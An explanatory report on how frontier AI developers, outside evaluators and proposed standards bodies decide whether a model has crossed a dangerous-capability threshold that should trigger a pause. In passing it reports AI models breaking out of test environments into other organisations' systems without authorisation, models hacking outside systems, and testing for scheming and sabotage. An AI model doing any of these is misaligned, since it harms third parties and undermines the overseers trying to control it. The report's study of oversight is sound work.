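# Letting external evaluators decide whether an AI pause threshold has been crossed

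## How AI developers now decide whether a threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which an AI model's developer must add safeguards or stop. A model crosses one common threshold, for biological weapons, if it can give someone with only basic scientific training real help in making a known biological threat. Other thresholds cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The companies that train the most capable models began publishing thresholds in 2023, along with promises about what they would do on reaching one. The survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

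Some of the promises are pause commitments, in which the developer agrees to stop training, internally using or releasing a model if a stated condition holds. In the form that METR describes, the developer halts if a worrying capability emerges before it can put the matching protections in place. The commitment takes effect only when someone concludes that the condition holds, and at present the developer makes that judgment. Several proposals would give the decision to an external evaluator, a private or governmental body that tests models or reviews the developer's evidence. All of these proposals start from dissatisfaction with the current procedure.

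### Evidence, finding and action

Developers start by gathering evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. If doubt remains, slower work can follow, such as experts trying to elicit the ability from the model or a study in a biology laboratory. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below the actual threshold, to flag a model that may reach it before the next full assessment.

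Someone then has to make a threshold determination, the formal conclusion that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold. Test scores alone do not settle it. OpenAI says its determinations rest on "holistic judgment", which includes, for example, judging how sound the tests were. Two people with the same results could reach different conclusions. They could also wrongly rule that a model crossed the threshold (a false alarm) or wrongly rule that it did not (a miss).

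Action comes last. The developer adds safeguards, withholds the model, halts training or carries on.

This subject concerns the decision on whether a threshold has been crossed. It is easy to confuse with the other two steps, which outsiders can take part in without deciding anything. A laboratory that hands over test results supplies evidence, and so, for the most part, do the four organisations whose staff now work on site under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Enforcing a halt and checking that a rival has also halted are separate problems.

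### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

All three companies decide for themselves whether their own models have crossed a threshold. The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
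|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | In-house experts draft it; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | Google, with no named decision-maker |
| Who signs off | The same two people; in some cases also the board and a trust | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse | No named person or body |
| Outside input the developer must seek | Review of one narrow class of reports, or when the trust asks | None in every case; outside testing "when available and feasible" | None in every case; outside experts "as needed" |
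| Remaining promise to pause | Delay in two scenarios that depend on rivals | Halt development at the "Critical" level until suitable safeguards exist on paper | Implicit, in the conditions for further development |

OpenAI separates the finding from the decision more than the other two do. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads a report on the test results and concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs more study. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, then makes every final decision. This person can override the group's conclusion or act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This person also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. There is a real check on the decision, though still inside the company, because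 a committee of OpenAI's board can review the outcome and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's framework also contains the plainest pause commitment of the three. Models that reach its "High" level need safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than that developer.

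In August 2026 OpenAI applied these rules to a model called Astra. It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it reached on 7 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned run on hold. A separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had added to the pressure on OpenAI. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security rules, while many other workloads stayed paused. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reported that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company released it two days later with stronger protections, according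 to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The episode supports self-assessment in one respect. OpenAI reached the conclusion that would cost it more, published it quickly and slowed its own training. But it was also up to OpenAI to judge whether the new controls met the Critical standard for safeguards, and so whether its promise to halt had been kept or had lapsed. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after the preliminary finding, it was still planning the revision. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but the company was still drafting the framework for that.

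Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its decisions on the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Internal specialists write each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will build or release. After that, their decision goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its public mission. The report needs both bodies' approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway.

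Anthropic must obtain outside review when it has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of its report omits too much for a reader to judge that conclusion. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, have about 30 days to comment and may disagree publicly, but they cannot change the finding. The bigger limitation is that review is compulsory only if Anthropic itself concludes that the threshold has been crossed. Outside review is most needed when the company wrongly concludes that it has not, but in that case the policy provides for review only if the Trust requests it.

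Google DeepMind publishes the least about who decides. It compares a model's abilities with what it calls Critical Capability Levels and brings in outside experts at its discretion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, rates the latest version an improvement overall but finds its governance section thin. That section does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google lists conditions that make a model acceptable for "further development or deployment", so a model that fails them should in principle go no further. For misuse risks, though, the deployment safeguards apply only to external release. The only remaining restraint on further development is the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google can meet that condition by judging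 its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

### What Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's policy was once the standard example of a pause commitment. The 2023 text, which PC Gamer quotes, obliged the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the substance by publicly committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also traces the promise to the first version of the policy. Under those versions, the commitment depended on how dangerous Anthropic's own model was, regardless of what other companies were doing.

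Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy on 24 February. The company now sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold and states that it cannot commit to doing so alone. It still makes two conditional promises to delay. First, if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

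That leaves out the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the case that worried Anthropic enough to prompt the change. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The argument is persuasive, but it makes it harder to decide whether the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic must now judge its rivals' models as well as its own. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either scenario applies.

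Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard its rewrite of the policy as a broken commitment. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. That freedom was never in doubt, and it gives an outside evaluator nothing to decide.

### Findings made out of caution

Developers sometimes apply stricter safeguards without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections, which are aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. It had not concluded that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate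 a computer and carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of that level.

In both cases the company treated its model as dangerous until it could show otherwise. This makes missing a dangerous model less likely but causes more false alarms. These cases are the best evidence that a developer can make a decision that is inconvenient for it.

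Neither finding stopped a release, however, and the added burden was moderate. Anthropic had published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, so when it could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, it applied protections it had already been building. The company would face a much harder test if the same uncertainty obliged it to stop training. By February 2026 it was facing doubts of this more serious kind. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This time it did not treat the threshold as crossed as a precaution, but it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which addressed part of the concern.

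### The conflict of interest

The developer decides whether a threshold has been crossed, and it also loses the most if the answer is yes. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security standards had brought great cost and delay to its frontier research, and it put the overhead of monitoring its models at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. A false alarm places burdens like these on the developer. If the developer fails to detect a crossed threshold, the harm would fall largely on other people. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer that weighed only its own losses would accept more missed crossings than the public would.

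When the evidence is ambiguous, even staff acting in good faith have to choose which test results to trust and how long to keep trying to get a model to show an ability. The more subjective the assessment, the more room they have to reach the conclusion that lets work continue.

The developer also writes the definition that it applies. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. The new text specifies that the threshold has not been crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration. That may well be correct, and Anthropic recorded the change openly. But the revision came five months after the company reported trouble ruling out that the threshold had been crossed, and outsiders have no good way to tell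 whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

Control over staff raises a similar difficulty. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Either way, OpenAI's leadership decides what resources this work receives.

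Some pressures, however, favor honest findings. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously, so many people could notice and report a plainly dishonest finding. Critics can also check a company's conduct against its published framework, though these frameworks are weak by the standards of other industries. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical fields, and no company earned more than 35%. Few companies had specified the level of capability at which they would pause development, and without that an outside evaluator would have little to apply.

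Although Anthropic now relies on self-assessment, it writes in its current policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

### What the law requires

Legislators have so far relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, as amended, closely follows SB 53 and also leaves the assessment to the developer.

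The European Union goes further on evidence through its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they search and find no qualified evaluator. Each signatory then decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act, can challenge that decision afterwards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance document for the Californian and European rules, and said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

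## The view that developers should decide, with outside review

One response to the conflict of interest is to let the developer decide whether the threshold has been crossed and have outsiders check its reasoning. Supporters of this view can accept that the developer is biased. They can argue that competent reviewers will expose a self-serving conclusion, and that letting those reviewers decide would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

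### The case for the developer

Supporters of this view argue that the developer knows the model best, can act fastest, can protect secrets, and should not be able to hand responsibility for its product to someone else.

Knowledge of the model and its tests matters most when the model is close to a threshold. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model cannot hack, or that someone configured its tools badly. The people who trained the model and built the test are in the best position to tell. An outsider has to reconstruct what they know, which is hard. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its report on third-party assessment notes that repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules.

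A developer can also stop at once, without needing an outside ruling. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

A thorough outside review gives more people access to dangerous material. Evaluators may need a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one, and a detailed account of the safeguards can help an attacker get around them. The Forum therefore recommends that developers give evaluators only the information they need.

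The premise about responsibility is that a developer might look less hard for problems if an outside body could clear its model, because it could point to the clearance after an accident. A developer that made the decision itself could not shift the blame to an outside body.

### What outside reviewers would do

The Frontier Model Forum assigns three functions to third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

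In confirmation, reviewers examine the developer's own work. They can rerun its tests, especially those with results close to a threshold, as in the Forum's example of a developer who reports that a model falls narrowly short of the level for autonomous AI research. They can also check whether a test measures the right ability, since a quiz about pathogens may show only that a model knows general microbiology. Or they can trace the argument from the evidence to the conclusion, looking for faults such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Tracing the argument comes closest to checking a threshold determination, but the Forum acknowledges that reviewers then work from documents, which describe how the developer intended its safeguards to operate and may not match how they perform under stress.

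For robustness, assessors apply their own methods. METR uses its own tasks to measure how well models do AI research. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. Other testers attack the safeguards as a criminal might. If different methods lead to the same answer, that is stronger evidence than the developer's result alone. But the Forum also counts work by the developer's own staff here, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests.

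Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks. For example, biosecurity specialists might help it design a test. They work for the developer's internal team and usually do not judge its conclusions.

Outside assessments leave the decision with the developer. The Forum says they "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance, and it lets developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors look. A company could hire biologists to help write its tests and truthfully report outside involvement, even if nobody outside the company had checked its conclusion.

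### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In an accord signed on 29 September 2026, six companies promised to make outside review a regular part of their work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Donald Trump signed it with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The signing followed several disclosures that AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

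The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and guard against models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
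2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord gives the auditor no power to stop a release. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work and reports the findings, and the board committee must see that any problems are fixed. The accord does not require the auditor to determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A company could have excellent monitoring, pass its audit and still draw the wrong conclusion from what the monitoring detected.

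The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Several of them gave the White House similar pledges in 2023. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that some of those pledges called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The new accord does require each company to engage an auditor, and it makes a board committee responsible for acting on the reports.

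The six companies received their first deadlines on 3 December, when they met the White House's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, so an auditor may start work before there are standards to audit against. The companies "will aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January, according to wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

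Opinions differ on how much the accord settles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). By November, he was calling for a law that would let the government block risky training.

### Objections to binding rulings

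Developers often welcome outside review of their models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised Trump's June 2026 order on government review of frontier models before release. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", with technical expertise and broad input. Developers are less willing to support a binding ruling, which they could not set aside on their own.

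The practical objections are that there are too few competent evaluators, standards are inconsistent, and outside assessment risks leaks and delay. The Frontier Model Forum raises all of these as limits on third-party assessment in general but does not discuss binding rulings. They are stronger objections to binding rulings than to advice, because a developer would have to obey a ruling even if it were wrong.

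**Too few evaluators.** After Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the main safety decisions were left to little more than the judgment of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It suggested strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious approach. An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could currently do such an audit, that it felt like a "fabricated option", and that its absence did not show a lack of ambition. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, had also described the need for respected outside organisations that could adjudicate competently as the most urgent safety problem the company could not directly solve.

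The employee cited *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, in which METR said nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on them had been informal pilots or research collaborations under a confidentiality agreement, and it had no right or responsibility to disclose what it found.

Others read the disclaimer differently. One commenter said that METR had wanted to try auditing but had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and that Anthropic could provide both the access and permission to publish. A METR staff member conceded that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading developer at short notice, but wrote that developers' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. The staff member added that it would be misleading to conclude that outsiders could do nothing useful.

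Events since then mostly support METR's account. Anthropic gave METR staff access close to an employee's in October 2026, OpenAI let in four outside organisations a month later, and METR now publishes its own assessments of developers' conclusions. Evaluators may also have become more capable, but developers could have provided much of what was missing in 2024. Evaluators are still in short supply. Ruling on every leading developer's models by a deadline takes far more people than reviewing a few of them by agreement, and six companies are now looking for auditors at the same time.

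The Forum warns that without shared technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and others cannot easily compare the results. Two competent evaluators could therefore give opposite rulings on the same model. Government involvement does not automatically fix this. In August 2026 the US government was keeping its rules for frontier models private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A developer that cannot read the criteria can hardly prepare for a ruling or contest one. These problems are a good reason to write and publish standards before making rulings binding. They are a weaker reason to prefer self-assessment, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already apply different definitions to their own models, and a single evaluator would at least apply the same one to all three.

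Every additional organisation that holds a hazardous model or an account of its weaknesses is another target for thieves. But a reviewer who only gives advice needs to see much the same evidence as one who gives a ruling, so the risk of leaks applies to this view as well as to its rivals. That risk is a reason to limit access and vet evaluators. In-house testing has risks too. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from its test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

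Time pressure affects testing even when the developer does it alone. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had switched from assessments every three months to every six months, partly because the shorter cycle made its teams run frequent evaluations when they could have been running more thorough ones and improving their methods. An outside evaluator would add time for contracts, security checks and getting to know the model. This delay could be expensive for a developer whose rivals are about to release something similar.

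OpenAI's quick halt in September shows why a developer must be free to stop without permission. Outside rulings need not remove that freedom, because a rule could let the company halt whenever it likes and require a ruling only before it continues. The need to stop quickly is not a reason to give the developer the final say on continuing.

### Knowledge, responsibility and the conflict of interest

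Developers usually do know their models best, but they can still know much less than the decision requires. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models, it reported that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" their abilities, meaning that better prompting, tools and training would probably have brought out more. It later acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An Anthropic employee defended the finding, saying the model was so far from the thresholds that better testing would probably not have changed the answer. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical piece, agreed that this risk was low. If the model had been close to a threshold, the same shortcomings could have led Anthropic to miss that it had crossed.

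That discussion also shows that outsiders can misread a developer's policy. The critic had accused Anthropic of wrongly describing one of its thresholds as a mere warning line, but withdrew the charge after other readers worked through the policy's confusing wording. An evaluator with authority to rule could have made the same mistake, with worse effects. This suggests that evaluators need to hear the developer's explanation before reaching a conclusion, which is possible whoever makes the final decision.

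The 2024 exchange gives some support to the premise about responsibility. In it, the METR staff member imagined a formal arrangement under which METR sometimes lacked the capacity to run its evaluations. The staff member expected that in most such cases METR would want to say publicly that the developer was doing its part and that the gaps were METR's fault. That would be fair to the developer, but a model might be released untested while a small nonprofit took the blame.

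A developer can be responsible for its releases without having the final say over them. An evaluator could have the power to forbid a release but not to excuse one, so the developer would still be answerable for anything it released. Responsibility also means little if a company faces no consequences for neglecting it. In October the White House task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord contains no penalty.

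The most serious problem with this view is that a developer can be knowledgeable and honest and still have a conflict of interest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that society loses 1 unit from a false alarm and 19 from a miss. It is then better for society to treat the threshold as crossed whenever the chance that the model has crossed it is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If the developer bears the full loss from a false alarm but only 4 of the 19 units from a miss, its own cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At a true chance of 10%, a developer that considers only its own losses will carry on when the public would want it to stop. More testing will improve its estimate of the chance but won't correct its cut-off.

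Outside review can narrow this gap if reviewers are free to publish. A developer that overrides a public warning and turns out to be wrong will probably lose more than one that nobody warned, which lowers its cut-off. How far the cut-off falls depends on whether customers, investors, courts or legislators respond. Developers can fairly reply that, by the same calculation, an evaluator that loses nothing from false alarms will raise them too readily.

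Developers have not always heeded warnings. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day Brockman signed the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A public warning from an auditor would have been harder to dismiss. But even complete openness leaves the decision with the developer. GovAI notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy allows the company to announce that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed.

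Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with openly admitting that it had rewritten its policy, but argues that the change also made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another in future. The public is already wary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

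The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's four steps into law. If Congress enacted them unchanged, a company would have to hire an auditor and fix any faulty controls the auditor found. But the company could still conclude, against the auditor's advice, that its model had not crossed a threshold.

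## The view that an independent private evaluator should decide

On this view, a private organisation with no stake in the result decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and the developer has to accept the ruling. The developer still supplies much of the evidence and argues its case, much as a company does before an arbitrator.

Part of the argument comes from other industries. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of whether their own products are safe. They found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where to set its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

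The gap in outside testing is clearest for AI self-improvement, one of the three dangers that OpenAI's framework tracks. For the other two, the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with that model, listed outside testers: SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for biological risk, and CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and a firm called Irregular for cyber risk. Nobody from outside tested for self-improvement, even though crossing that threshold would oblige OpenAI to slow its own research. Some critics of the framework concluded that independent bodies must decide whether thresholds have been crossed, because a company whose business depends on continuing should not certify that it may do so. One version of the idea would have an independent body order a halt once models can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months.

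The critics want an outside tester for self-improvement and, separately, a private evaluator to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. An outside tester would supply missing evidence, but OpenAI had outside testers for biology and cyber and still made those determinations itself. Supporters of giving the decision to a private evaluator have proposed three ways to do it.

### A contract, a licence or a standards body

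The simplest design needs no legislation. A developer names an evaluator in its safety policy, signs a contract that guarantees the evaluator access, and promises not to continue training or release a model until the evaluator rules that the model is below the threshold.

Existing arrangements, including METR's close access to Anthropic, do not include that promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate for the company, which wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. That understanding would make an evaluator competent to rule on whether a threshold has been crossed, but Anthropic has not agreed to obey such a ruling.

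Even if it did, the company could rewrite its own promise, as it rewrote its pause commitment in February. A contract with a fixed term and a long notice period would make that harder to do quietly. So would publishing reports frequently, because people would notice if they stopped. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear mechanisms for escalating a concern. But under an ordinary contract, only the evaluator could sue over a broken promise, and a nonprofit that hopes to be invited back has little reason to sue.

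In the second design, the state licenses private verifiers. California considered a version in 2025 in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" based on each one's plan for assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer could then apply to one of them for certification. The attorney general could withdraw a designation, for instance if the organisation lost its independence from the AI industry.

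Certification was voluntary, and certified developers would have received some legal protection if their models later caused harm. A developer that failed to get certified could still have released its model, so verifiers could not have forced it to stop. Developers could also have chosen among verifiers, which would have given verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year, and in the autumn California enacted SB 53, with its disclosure rules.

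Congress has since taken up the idea in a stronger form. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two bills that would have independent verification organisations evaluate advanced models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release such a model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would let the government block a dangerous model. The private verifier's work would therefore matter far more than under SB 813, but a public official would make the final decision on a release.

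The third design is a single industry-funded standards body that tests the models of every leading developer, including the one run by the design's best-known advocate.

### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would provide most of the new body's funding, because it would need to attract top technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing power.

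The body would first set benchmarks to determine which models count as "Frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security is involved, and update the tests perhaps every quarter. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass it before release in the US market.

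At that last stage, the proposal amounts to a binding private ruling, or something close to one. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members, including Turing Award winners, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would answer to the US government.

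The proposal restricts release much more firmly than training. A developer whose model failed could not sell it in the United States, but it could apparently keep using the model internally and training its successor. For dangers that arise during development, Hassabis says the system could be tightened, up to "coordinating a slowdown" among the leading companies "if deemed necessary". He does not specify who would deem it necessary or what evidence they would need, and a pause commitment that covers training depends on those details.

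A smaller problem is that the body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the developers whose models it was grading. Hassabis sees a risk that companies would train their models to do well on tests they knew, so he wants the body eventually to build its own tests and keep them secret.

*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, lists two rivals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, among those who praised the idea. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Later in July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that whether this type of regulator worked would depend on how it was designed.

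One of those choices has since been reversed. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with other companies on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to launch it without government oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) relays in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. A Chinese account of the same report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

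The new authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself, and nobody had defined its enforcement powers. FINRA can fine or expel a brokerage, and expulsion is a serious penalty because American law requires most brokerages to belong. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked one of the authority's rulings could leave.

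According to 李, some people in the industry also worry that the body could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open-source models, who would have little part in writing the standards. An established company on the board has an interest in lenient rulings on its own models and strict rulings on a newcomer's. Independent board members would help prevent both kinds of bias, provided they really are independent.

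### Is METR independent enough?

METR is the private evaluator people most often suggest for this role. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because of personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges argues that METR would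 probably have to recuse itself under the same standard.

METR's funding is less clear-cut. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. It also received ten million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that RAND's funders always meant the money for METR but concedes that this is unproven. These indirect links are stronger evidence of a shared circle of donors than of influence over any finding.

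The other complaints are about METR's size and power. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic can also withdraw the access it grants METR, and METR's staff know this.

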